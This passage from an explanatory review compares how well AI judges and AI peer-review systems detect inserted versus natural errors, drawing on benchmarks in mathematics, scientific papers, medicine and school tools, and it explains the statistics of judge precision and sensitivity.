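The columns for errors in the user's message are more relevant to AI judges. Qwen2.5-7B recovered from almost nine in ten of GPT-4.1's inserted errors but only about one in sixteen of its own natural ones. Harder problems explain some of this gap, since ProcessBench includes olympiad questions. But when Tsui left out the two hardest collections, the model's success on its own errors rose only to 12.5%, based on 64 cases. The model had also failed all of these problems before, so the result can't show whether it missed its errors because of the same misunderstanding that caused them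 or because the problems were hard. Either way, the model will miss most of the errors when it judges its own answers.

The blind spot may matter less for current models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% on average, and models with extended reasoning had little or none. Tsui found that the training data of ordinary models contained almost no examples of someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, which often include such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

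### Students' answers and models' answers

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of natural error, students' and models'. Mao and colleagues collected 224 handwritten answers from high-school examinations, 16 for each of 14 problems, and converted them to text. They then had seven fairly small models answer the same problems, telling each model that it was a high-school student but not asking for mistakes. They call the models' answers synthetic, though the errors are natural in the sense that the models were trying to solve the problems.

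Experts graded both sets by the same process, and four language models then graded them with a reference answer and a marking scheme. The spread of good and bad answers was similar in the two sets. In the table, a serious disagreement is a difference of at least two points from the expert's score. (The problems in the published examples are worth 14 points.)

| Judge | Exact score, models' answers | Exact score, students' answers | Serious disagreement, models' answers | Serious disagreement, students' answers |
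|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' answers than on the models'. Gemini's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the expert's score, rose from 1.24 to 2.96. DeepSeek's rose only from 7.12 to 7.57, mainly because it was already high on the models' answers. The marking scheme was clear enough to apply consistently. When a second expert regraded 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by two points or more.

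Changes to the grading method did not close the gap. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify each step before grading, the share of serious disagreements on students' answers rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When several graders voted, the share was 31.2%. In another test, Gemini and Qwen saw two graded student answers to the same problem as examples, but they still matched the expert's score on fewer than 40% of the students' answers, compared with 58.5% of the models' answers.

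Untidy presentation was another possible explanation for the gap, as it was in the tests with prose. The team had a model rewrite 72 student answers that Gemini had badly misgraded, putting them in textbook style but keeping every mistake. Gemini still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points. It might have graded some of the other eight more accurately on a second try even without the rewrite, so presentation seems to explain little of the gap.

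Mao and colleagues instead favour the explanation that students' reasoning is less familiar to language models. They measured the perplexity of the steps where answers had lost points. With Qwen3-8B, it was 90 for students' steps and 17 for models' steps, and two other language models showed the same pattern. Rewriting the students' steps in textbook style made them even less predictable. These results fit the explanation, but they compare students' answers with models' answers only as whole sets. The evidence would be stronger if judges also misgraded the least predictable answers most often within each set.

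The models' errors were also more alike than the students' errors. By a numerical measure of meaning, each model error was on average 35% closer to its nearest neighbours than each student error was. Some of this similarity probably comes from using only seven models, three of them from the Qwen family. Without the Qwen models, the difference shrank to 15%. (Removing answers also spreads out the ones that remain, so this comparison overstates the effect of the Qwen family.)

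The published examples suggest a simpler cause for at least some of the disagreement, which is that Gemini graded more leniently than the expert. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x. Gemini called this a major error but gave generous credit for the later steps, awarding 11 points out of 14 where the expert had given 2. Another student stated that all three sides of a triangle were 3 without showing why. Gemini assumed the missing algebra was correct and gave 14 points, while the expert gave 9.

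In the first example, the judge found the mistake but disagreed about how much it mattered. RealMath-Eval sorted 64 of Gemini's serious disagreements by cause: 26 concerned how severely to penalize a mistake such as a miscalculation, 20 concerned gaps in the logic, and 18 concerned skipped steps or incomplete presentation. The grading instructions may have contributed, because they told the judge to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. Models usually write out their steps in full, so a lenient judge has fewer gaps to overlook in their answers. RealMath-Eval therefore measures agreement with a strict marking scheme as well as the ability to find errors.

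A natural error is not necessarily suitable for a given test. Both sets in RealMath-Eval contain honest attempts, yet the same judge performs very differently on them. A school that wants a judge to grade homework needs to test it on students' mistakes, while a developer checking a model's solutions needs mistakes by that model, or at least by one of similar strength. ProcessBench's solutions come from 2024 models, so, like JudgeBench, it may not represent the mistakes newer models make.

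The judges' ranking changed less than their scores between the models' answers and the students' work. GPT-5.2 came third and DeepSeek last on both sets, while Gemini was slightly ahead of Qwen on the models' answers and slightly behind it on the students' work. A school that tested the judges only on models' answers would therefore have chosen Gemini, which was nearly as good as the best judge on students' work. But the school would have expected serious disagreements on about one answer in eight and found them on more than a quarter of its students' answers.

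## Errors in scientific papers: inserted contradictions and real withdrawals

In the 1990s, medical journals planted errors in manuscripts to see how many their human reviewers would find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. Researchers now plant errors to test AI review systems, which are critics that read a whole paper and write a referee's report.

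Scientific papers also provide natural errors, because authors sometimes withdraw or correct a paper and say what was wrong with it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues tested four review systems on inserted contradictions and withdrawn papers in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). They report that every system did worse on the real mistakes, but that result depends on which of their figures one compares.

### Contradictions placed by importance

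Teo and colleagues started with 257 papers from five recent AI conferences. At first they had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of the contradictions reversed a claim in the abstract and others changed a minor detail. To control severity, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro build a graph of each paper. The nodes are the paper's claims, evidence, methods, experimental details and theorems, and the links show which nodes support which. A node's distance is the number of links on the shortest path from it to a main claim, so main claims have distance 0.

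They then picked one node at random at each distance, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing it to contradict the original point. This produced 1,164 altered copies of papers, each with one contradiction. One of the papers shows that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can use its own image encoder to defend itself against images altered to fool it. In the copy altered at distance 0, the encoder can't do this without retraining or outside help. The copy altered at distance 3 has different experimental settings, such as 5 defence steps instead of 2.

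MLR, the team's own system, performed best of the four. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and goes through a paper three times, first to make an outline, then to take detailed notes and finally to write the review. The other three, LLM-Review, AI Reviewer and AgentReview, use OpenAI models. OpenAI's o3, given the original and altered paragraphs, judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. When MLR wrote four reviews of a paper, it was counted as successful if at least one of them caught the contradiction.

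With four reviews, MLR caught 73% of the contradictions at distance 0, 47% at distance 1 and 21% at distance 4. Teo and colleagues take the decline as a sign that distance measures severity, but it probably measures prominence too. A paper usually states its main claim in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of that claim clashes with text in several places, while an experimental setting may appear only once.

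The team also asked people to read 50 of the contradictions. These readers judged that 34% broke the flow from one sentence to the next, and that 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. There are no ratings of unaltered passages for comparison, and some papers read badly even without GPT-4.1's edits. Some of the breaks may also come from the contradictions themselves rather than from how GPT-4.1 worded them.

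The decline in MLR's detection rate with distance gives a rough limit on how much clumsy wording helped it find contradictions. GPT-4.1 wrote all the contradictions from the same instructions, so editing traces should be about equally common at every distance. If traces alone were enough to reveal a contradiction, MLR would have caught many more than 21% at distance 4. Traces therefore probably account for no more than about 21 of the 73 percentage points, unless MLR detected minor contradictions and left them out of its reviews.

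### The same systems on withdrawn papers

The real errors in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) came from WithdrarXiv-Check, a collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. To build it, Zhang and Abernethy started with 6,018 papers that seemed to have critical errors. Many withdrawal notes said only that the paper contained "some mistakes", so they used a model to pick out 2,190 notes that named an error. They then checked these by hand and removed, among others, errors that nobody could find from the paper alone, such as a bug in the code. They set aside 245 of the remaining 1,225 papers for testing.

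Teo and colleagues used the 211 test papers that had no more than 30 pages. They had o3 decide whether a review described exactly the problem in the withdrawal note, and told it to say no unless it was certain. This was sometimes too strict. One paper was withdrawn because of "a flaw in Lemma 9", and MLR's review had described the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 as not convincingly established, but o3 did not count this as a match. The team therefore added a looser version that counts a review if it mentions a similar problem.

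| System | Contradictions of a main claim | All contradictions | Withdrawn papers, loose match | Withdrawn papers, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, four reviews | 73.4% | 41.0% | – | – |
| MLR, one review | 60.8% | 28.3% | – | – |
| MLR, number of reviews not stated | – | – | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| LLM-Review | 14.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| AI Reviewer | 11.2% | 6.5% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.0% | 18.5% | 5.7% |

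All four systems did worse on the withdrawn papers only when their exact-match scores on those papers are compared with their scores on contradictions of a main claim. Under the loose match, AI Reviewer and AgentReview found a larger share of the real errors than of even these contradictions. AI Reviewer's exact-match score on the real errors was also higher than its score on all the contradictions together.

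### How much of MLR's gap could remain

MLR's 73.4% is 47 points higher than its 26.1%. The gap shrinks to 15 points if all the contradictions count, and to 2 points if MLR also writes only one review per paper. Using the exact match adds 10 points to each gap.

One argument for using only the most central contradictions is that the errors in withdrawn papers were also serious enough to undermine the work. But those errors were not necessarily prominent, since a false step in the proof of a lemma can invalidate a theorem without contradicting anything in the abstract.

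The two sets of papers also come from different fields. Half of the 211 withdrawn papers are in mathematics and only 31 are in computer science, while all the contradictions are in AI papers. Under the loose match, MLR found 24.8% of the errors in mathematics and 35.5% of those in computer science, though with so few computer science papers, the true rate for that field could be anywhere from about 21% to 53%. MLR also did better on shorter papers, finding 32.2% of the errors in papers of up to ten pages and 14.3% in those of more than twenty.

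If we use only the computer science papers and the loose match, the gap for contradictions of a main claim is still 25 to 38 points, depending on the number of reviews. For contradictions in general, the gap is at most about 5 points and could be reversed. Differences in prominence could explain part of the larger gap, and traces left by editing could explain another part.

Matching reviews to withdrawal notes with o3 adds more uncertainty. For contradictions, o3 was told exactly what had changed, and it recognised 86.8% of the correct detections in a sample of 50, but there is no such figure for the withdrawal notes. The loose match, which more than tripled AgentReview's score, may also give credit for vague complaints. There was no check on how often a review would match the note from an unrelated paper.

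Zhang and Abernethy's results show how much the choice of matching model can matter. They asked models for up to five critical problems in each paper instead of a review. o3 was credited with finding the recorded error in 80.4% of the papers when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, but in 50.2% when o3 matched the same answers. Gemini sometimes accepted a match on too little evidence. In one case, a model had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and Gemini called it "extremely likely" that this was the equation 13 mentioned in the note.

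Even the stricter figure is three times MLR's 16.1%, though both tests used much the same papers and the same matching model. Asking directly for errors may have helped, but so may the choice of model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a predecessor of the model in MLR, found only 12.2% by o3's count and reported no problem in 65% of the papers. When given the papers' LaTeX source (the text and formulas behind the PDF), it scored 26.5%. MLR's low score on withdrawn papers may therefore reflect how Claude models of that period read mathematical PDFs as much as the difficulty of finding natural errors.

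### When failing an easy test is informative

Teo and colleagues acknowledge that their contradictions may not resemble genuine mistakes. They argue that unnatural wording should only make the test easier, so the low scores still show a weakness. *MedHal-Loc* relies on similar reasoning. If this reasoning holds, a system detects natural errors no more often than inserted ones.

But a system can score badly without failing to notice errors. Leaving aside credit given by mistake, its score is

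$$R = v \times n \times m \times g ,$$

where $v$ is the share of inserted errors that a reader could detect from the material the system received, $n$ is the share of those that it notices, $m$ is the share of noticed errors that it mentions in its review, and $g$ is the share of mentioned errors that the grader recognises. The argument concerns only $n$. Teo and colleagues measured $g$ at 86.8%, but the other values are unknown. If $v$ and $m$ were both 80%, for example, MLR's 41% on all contradictions would mean that it had noticed about 74% of the detectable ones.

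$v$ is probably below 100%. If the CLIP paper gives the number of steps only once, changing it from 2 to 5 contradicts only the original paper, which the reviewer never sees. LLM-Review also cut off each paper after 6,500 tokens, so it couldn't detect an error beyond that point, or an earlier one that contradicted only the missing text.

When the team replaced the OpenAI model in LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4, they also removed the cut-off. LLM-Review's score on all contradictions then rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. The team credits the new model, but removing the cut-off may have contributed.

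The value of $m$ may also be low. MLR's final instructions tell it to "pick out a few points to focus on", so it could notice a contradiction and leave it out. *ProReviewer* (2026) gives direct evidence that this happens. Its system keeps a log while it reads, and the log contained some of the inserted errors that its reviews left out.

A system's instructions can matter more than the errors themselves. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had Gemini 3.1 Pro review machine-learning papers with inserted errors. The model found 11.1% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 51.1% when given detailed instructions to check the mathematics, numbers and citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had inserted the errors itself, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower score.

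The argument also assumes that inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones. The bugs planted for CriticGPT were not easier for people to find. Under the loose match, AI Reviewer and AgentReview did better on withdrawn papers than on inserted contradictions. These results may only mean that the loose match was generous, but they don't support the assumption.

Missing inserted errors is good evidence that a system would also miss real ones if it receives the whole paper, is told to report errors, and the errors it misses are plainly visible. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes one such case, the PaperAudit-Bench detector, which was built on a 14-billion-parameter model to find errors in papers. It caught under 3% of all the inserted errors and under 5% of the blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

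Even with the whole paper available, the Claude version of LLM-Review caught only 35% of the contradictions of a main claim. The same model might find many more if asked to look for them, but the result is still good evidence that its reviews are unreliable, because an error that the system noticed but didn't mention doesn't help someone who reads only the finished review.

### Are GPT-5's errors harder to find?

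The argument fails for *FLAWS* because Xi and colleagues deliberately removed the easy errors. They took 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims. For each claim, the same model then inserted an error that would invalidate it. The model could change several passages to keep the paper consistent, so readers can't always find the error by looking for inconsistent passages, as they can with Teo and colleagues' contradictions.

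Two fresh copies of the model that inserted each error then checked it. One judged whether the error was too easy, and the other searched the altered paper for it. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that failed either check. They kept at most one error per paper from each model, which left 713 errors, 448 inserted by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5.

Five models then searched the papers, and each could return up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 scored best, finding 39.1% of the errors. The table shows the results separately for each of the two models that inserted the errors.

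| Model searching for errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors found | GPT-5's errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five models found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, but it also filtered them much more strictly. Of its 9,154 errors, 7% passed the filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's 4,025. Most of this difference comes from the first check, in which GPT-5 rejected about four fifths of its own errors as too easy and Gemini rejected about a sixth. In the search that followed, the two models found similar shares of the remaining errors. Xi and colleagues mention the filters as a possible explanation. Running both sets of errors through the same filter would help settle the question.

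The five models rank in the same order in both columns. Similarly, the ranking of judges mostly held when Li, Liu and colleagues changed the model that wrote their flawed answers. The ranking in *FLAWS* partly reflects how many passages the models returned. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine, while the other three returned four or five. If only the first passage counts, GPT-5 found 9.0% of the errors and Grok 4 found 8.8%.

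When different models insert the errors in different fields, an effect of the inserting model can be mistaken for an effect of the field. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro inserted those in machine-learning papers. With the same detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For citation errors, it found 18% and 58%. The paper's explanation is that models know the machine-learning literature better, and that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose more of its citation errors. This is plausible, but Gemini may instead have inserted citation errors that were easier to recognise.

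People who build tests also adjust the difficulty to suit the systems they are testing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers with help from Claude. The first version was too easy to be useful, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting information instead of adding mistakes. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system then found 71 errors. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

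Litvak's 71% therefore partly reflects a decision about how hard to make the test. Litvak also says that nobody knows how the inserted errors compare with those in real psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* reports that its best system found 71.6% of the inserted errors across eight fields, which Litvak calls a very similar result. But a different choice of errors could have changed either figure a lot.

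### Real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark that uses only natural errors. The errors came from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research. Son and colleagues kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could find it in the paper itself. The benchmark has 91 errors from 83 papers dated 2024 or later. Of the 91 errors, 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

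o3 had the best score, finding 21.1% of the errors on average. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a recorded error. Son and colleagues count the rest as false alarms. They looked at some of the models' reports with experts and thought that further genuine errors were very unlikely, but 83 research papers probably contain some that nobody has acknowledged.

Average scores also conceal large differences between types of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated images and under 5% of the mathematical errors. Duplicated images were so common among the candidates that the team removed some to keep them from dominating the benchmark. The errors are real, but the team partly chose the mix, and a different mix could have put GPT-4.1 ahead of o3 overall.

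Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report much higher scores on part of SPOT, a set of 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) when it read each paper once. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

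The paper compares these figures with o3's 21.1%, but that score covers all types of error, including errors in images, none of which o3 caught. The 62.6% for equations and proofs is a closer comparison, although it allowed four attempts. The grading differed too, since Son and colleagues required both the right location and the right description, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description and checked every grade by hand. The newer systems may also have had access to the answers, because corrections and withdrawal notes from 2024 may have been in Gemini's training data and Google's tool can search the web. Zhang and Abernethy switched off web search because a model might find the withdrawal notes online, but Jayaram and colleagues don't mention doing so.

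Still, at least one of the detections looks like real mathematical work and took much more than comparing two passages that disagree. A paper in mathematical analysis relied on a false claim about certain maps between Banach spaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim when it read the paper once, but Google's tool constructed a counterexample, which showed that the main theorem was invalid.

The tool was tested on only 29 errors, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Its measured rate of 89.7% is still higher than the best scores on the inserted errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* and Litvak's benchmark, which range from 70.6% to 81.1%. The systems, subjects and grading all differ, so this doesn't show that natural errors are easier to find, but it is difficult to reconcile with a general rule that they are harder.

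## Inserted errors as a check on judges in medicine and schools

When an AI judge checks answers for patients or schoolchildren, its operators need to know which mistakes it will miss. Serious natural errors may be too rare to test this, so developers insert some. Two studies from 2026 did so and got opposite results. Scoring by rubric missed most of the errors inserted into medical answers, while an education company's judges caught every failure in their test set. The medical result is better evidence about natural errors.

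### Harmful errors in good medical answers

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to the answer's score. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether adding a harmful error to a good answer lowers this score.

OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks. A smaller Gemini model, which did not see the rubrics, then made copies of the answers with one error in each. The 13 types of error came from earlier studies of medical AI and included wrong doses, invented studies and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. Before an error was inserted, two other models had to agree that the answer could contain that type of error.

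Each insertion had to pass two checks. A program limited the size of the edit, to six tokens in the case of a wrong dose. A judge model then checked that the edit added exactly one new error, that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. It also looked for leftover contradictions, like those in altered mathematical solutions. In one example from its instructions, a blood thinner is prescribed for three months. If the inserting model shortens the course to three weeks but leaves a later line about a review at three months, the judge must reject the edit.

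Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the pairs with the change highlighted. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the change could affect diagnosis or treatment. In one answer about a child's ear infection, the inserting model had replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which can cause a dangerous condition called Reye's syndrome in children. The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69% of the time, and disagreed most about errors such as invented studies and overconfidence. Their judgments support the claim that most of the inserted errors matter, but nobody asked the reviewers whether the errors looked like natural mistakes.

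Farrow and colleagues also found an unintended clue in MedHallu, an existing set of true and invented medical answers. In the 1,000 pairs they used, 510 of the true answers depended on a particular study, often through phrases such as "our findings", but only about 7% of the invented ones did. A judge could have used this difference to tell true answers from invented ones, so the team dropped those 510 pairs from its experiment.

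### Errors that no criterion covers

On HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the original answer scored higher than the faulty copy in only 31.1% of pairs. The two tied in 57.7%, and the faulty copy scored higher in 11.2%. Ties rose to 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

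Even the 31.1% probably includes some luck. When Farrow and colleagues repeated the grading with the same judge, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs. If chance favours each answer equally often and explains every win by the faulty copy, the rubrics detected only about 20% of the errors.

The table shows how detection varied by type on HealthBench. The clinicians' figures are based on just 18 reviews per type.

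| Inserted error | Reviews saying care could change | Original scored higher | No specific criterion on the altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |
| Invented study | 50% | 18.8% | 95% |

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should mention emergency care, but can't foresee every number the answer might get wrong. Missing criteria are only part of the explanation, since even relevant criteria favoured the original answer only 22 percentage points more often than the faulty one. A criterion counted as relevant to a dose error if it referred to the drug, so an answer with the wrong dose could still meet it.

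Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors are less representative of real output than natural hallucinations. They accepted this to isolate the effect of one known error. The gaps in the rubrics should matter for natural errors too, because a rubric that never mentions a threshold can't be used to catch a wrong one, whether the error is inserted or natural. Unlike the argument about failing an easy test, this reasoning doesn't assume that inserted errors are easier to find.

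The percentages are less likely to apply elsewhere, because the mix of errors depended on which ones could be inserted into each answer. An invented study can be added to almost any answer, and 436 of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs had this error.

The team also tried a rubric that named each type of error. With it, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still reported fabrication in 29 of the answers. It did the same for 8 of 10 answers citing older real studies. The judge was evidently reacting to the citations and couldn't tell whether the studies existed, so the 90.6% would have been misleading without this control.

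Checking statements against web searches had a similar problem. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, the checker picked out the inserted error as a claim 88.7% of the time and found no support for it in 87.5% of those cases. It also found no support for the original wording in 55.3% of pairs, though some of those original statements may have been wrong.

### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool makes lesson planners, chatbots and other AI tools for schools. Its 21 judges each look for one kind of failure, such as flattery, factual errors or mishandling a student in distress. The judges send suspicious answers to analysts instead of blocking them, and the analysts may then change the product.

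Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the company's judges raised 140,000 flags in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second judge model failed to confirm 94% of them. The team responded by choosing a model for each judge separately and rewording many of the instructions so that only clear failures counted. It also had 16 of the judges check each answer up to five times and flag it only if every check found a failure.

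The team used two synthetic sets to check these changes. For the first, the team created 2,482 risky prompts with help from models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them normally, so any mistakes in its answers are elicited errors. Before the changes, 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags were correct (0.6%), and afterwards 43 of 88 were correct (48.9%).

This is a large improvement, but neither figure shows how precise the flags would be in live use. The team had tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases, and the prompts were riskier than ordinary ones. The two audits also used different methods, so the first may have missed some correct flags, though even 43 correct flags out of 4,002 would be only 1.1%. A bigger limitation is that 30 of the 43 correct flags were on answers that were cut off or malformed, so the 48.9% is weak evidence about flags for flattery or bad teaching.

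The second set contains 570 egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The team chose the kinds of failure, generated prompts, and for most kinds had a language model write deliberately bad answers. Commercial models refused to write realistic failures involving self-harm or abuse, so people wrote those with help from an older model, WizardLM. In one case, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in an essay and the AI comments only on the writing. In another, the AI lavishly praises weak work.

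Before the changes, the 21 judges' detection rates ranged from 73.3% to 100%. Afterward, every judge caught all its cases. But the way Rohlfs and colleagues built and used the set made a perfect score likely. People reviewed every case and dropped any that were borderline or on which people and AI judges disagreed. The team also rejected any version of the four most critical judges that missed a case. They acknowledge an "inherent circularity" and say they found no other way to build a stable check.

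The set still led the team to reject one proposed version of the student-safety judge, because it accepted an answer that ignored a distressed student's message. An unedited answer in the first set exposed a less obvious failure. In the middle of a conversation about schoolwork, a student had mentioned writing a note the night before, and the AI had not responded to this. Some versions of the judge accepted that answer too, so the team ruled them out.

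### Perfect on obvious failures, unknown on subtle ones

Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 errors, 50 egregious and 950 subtle. A judge that catches all the egregious errors and 20% of the subtle ones finds 240, or 24%. A judge that catches all the egregious errors and 80% of the subtle ones finds 810, or 81%. Both would score 100% on a test containing only egregious errors. That score guarantees only that a judge catches at least 5% of all errors, which is the egregious share, and that share can't be determined from the test.

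Requiring several runs to agree can make this worse. If five runs were independent and all had to agree, an error that the judge notices 99% of the time would still be flagged in 95% of cases, but one that it notices half the time would be flagged in only 3%. Repeated runs of one model aren't independent, and going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40% on average for three of MagicSchool's critical judges. But the rule still removes more detections of subtle errors than of obvious ones, and a test set of egregious errors would barely show the loss. MagicSchool does record split verdicts, but gives them lower priority.

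### Why rare errors make most flags wrong

Precision depends on how common errors are. If $\pi$ is the share of answers with an error, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to 100,000 answers and a judge that catches 90% of errors and flags 2% of sound answers.

| Answers with an error | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
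|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The judge is equally good in every row. Analysts who tested it on a set in which half the answers are wrong would conclude that they could trust almost every flag, but in the last row they would read about 22 false alarms for each real error. The bug detector built by He and colleagues lost most of its precision in the same way when they added realistic amounts of correct code.

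In the last row, raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase it to 47%. MagicSchool was therefore right to concentrate on false alarms, but its egregious set couldn't measure them because it contains no sound answers.

Error rates also vary a lot between settings. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The judge in the table would have a precision of about 40% at the lowest rate and 99% at the highest.

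*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing judges by the average of their detection rate and the share of sound answers they accept. This average doesn't depend on how common errors are. It makes sense for choosing between judges, but the judge in the table would score 94% in every row, including the one where 96% of its flags are wrong.

### A minimum from inserted errors, the rest from live answers

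A set of inserted errors can be used to show that a judge has at least a certain sensitivity, or detection rate, on errors like those in the set. If the judge catches all $n$ cases, the lower end of the 95% range is $0.025^{1/n}$. That gives 73.5% for MagicSchool's smallest set, which has 12 cases, and 95.4% for its largest, which has 79. Reaching 99% would take about 370 cases, all caught. These figures assume that the cases are a fair sample of the failures they represent and that nobody tuned the judge on them.

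Using the result for other errors can be seriously misleading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a standard way to estimate the true error rate from a judge's flags. In the notation used here, if the judge flags a share $p$ of all answers, the estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose 1% of answers contain an error, and the judge catches 24% of the errors and flags 2% of the sound answers. The judge would then flag 2.22% of all answers. The formula recovers the 1% if it uses the 24% detection rate, but gives 0.22% if it uses the 100% rate measured on a set of egregious errors. A school that used the 100% rate would think its AI made less than a quarter of the errors it actually makes.

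Lee and colleagues instead estimate $r$ and $f$ from answers that people have labelled. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% range narrower than ten percentage points, which is still far too wide for errors that occur once in a thousand answers. Using rates measured elsewhere is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates for several models without a specific justification.

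Precision is fairly easy to measure on live output, because people only need to label a random sample of the flags. Estimating how many errors the judge misses requires labelling answers that it accepted, and when errors are rare, people must label a great many. In the last row of the table, the judge misses 10 errors among 97,912 accepted answers. If people read 3,000 of those at random, they will probably find no errors. That result would still be compatible with an error rate as high as about 0.1%, or 98 missed errors, so they could conclude only that the judge catches at least about 48% of errors.

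MagicSchool's second judge rechecked only the flags, so its 94% figure doesn't measure missed errors. The company had earlier tried random samples of real answers, but they contained too few true failures to be useful. It now relies on user reports to find kinds of failure that its synthetic sets don't cover, which works only if a user notices the problem and reports it.
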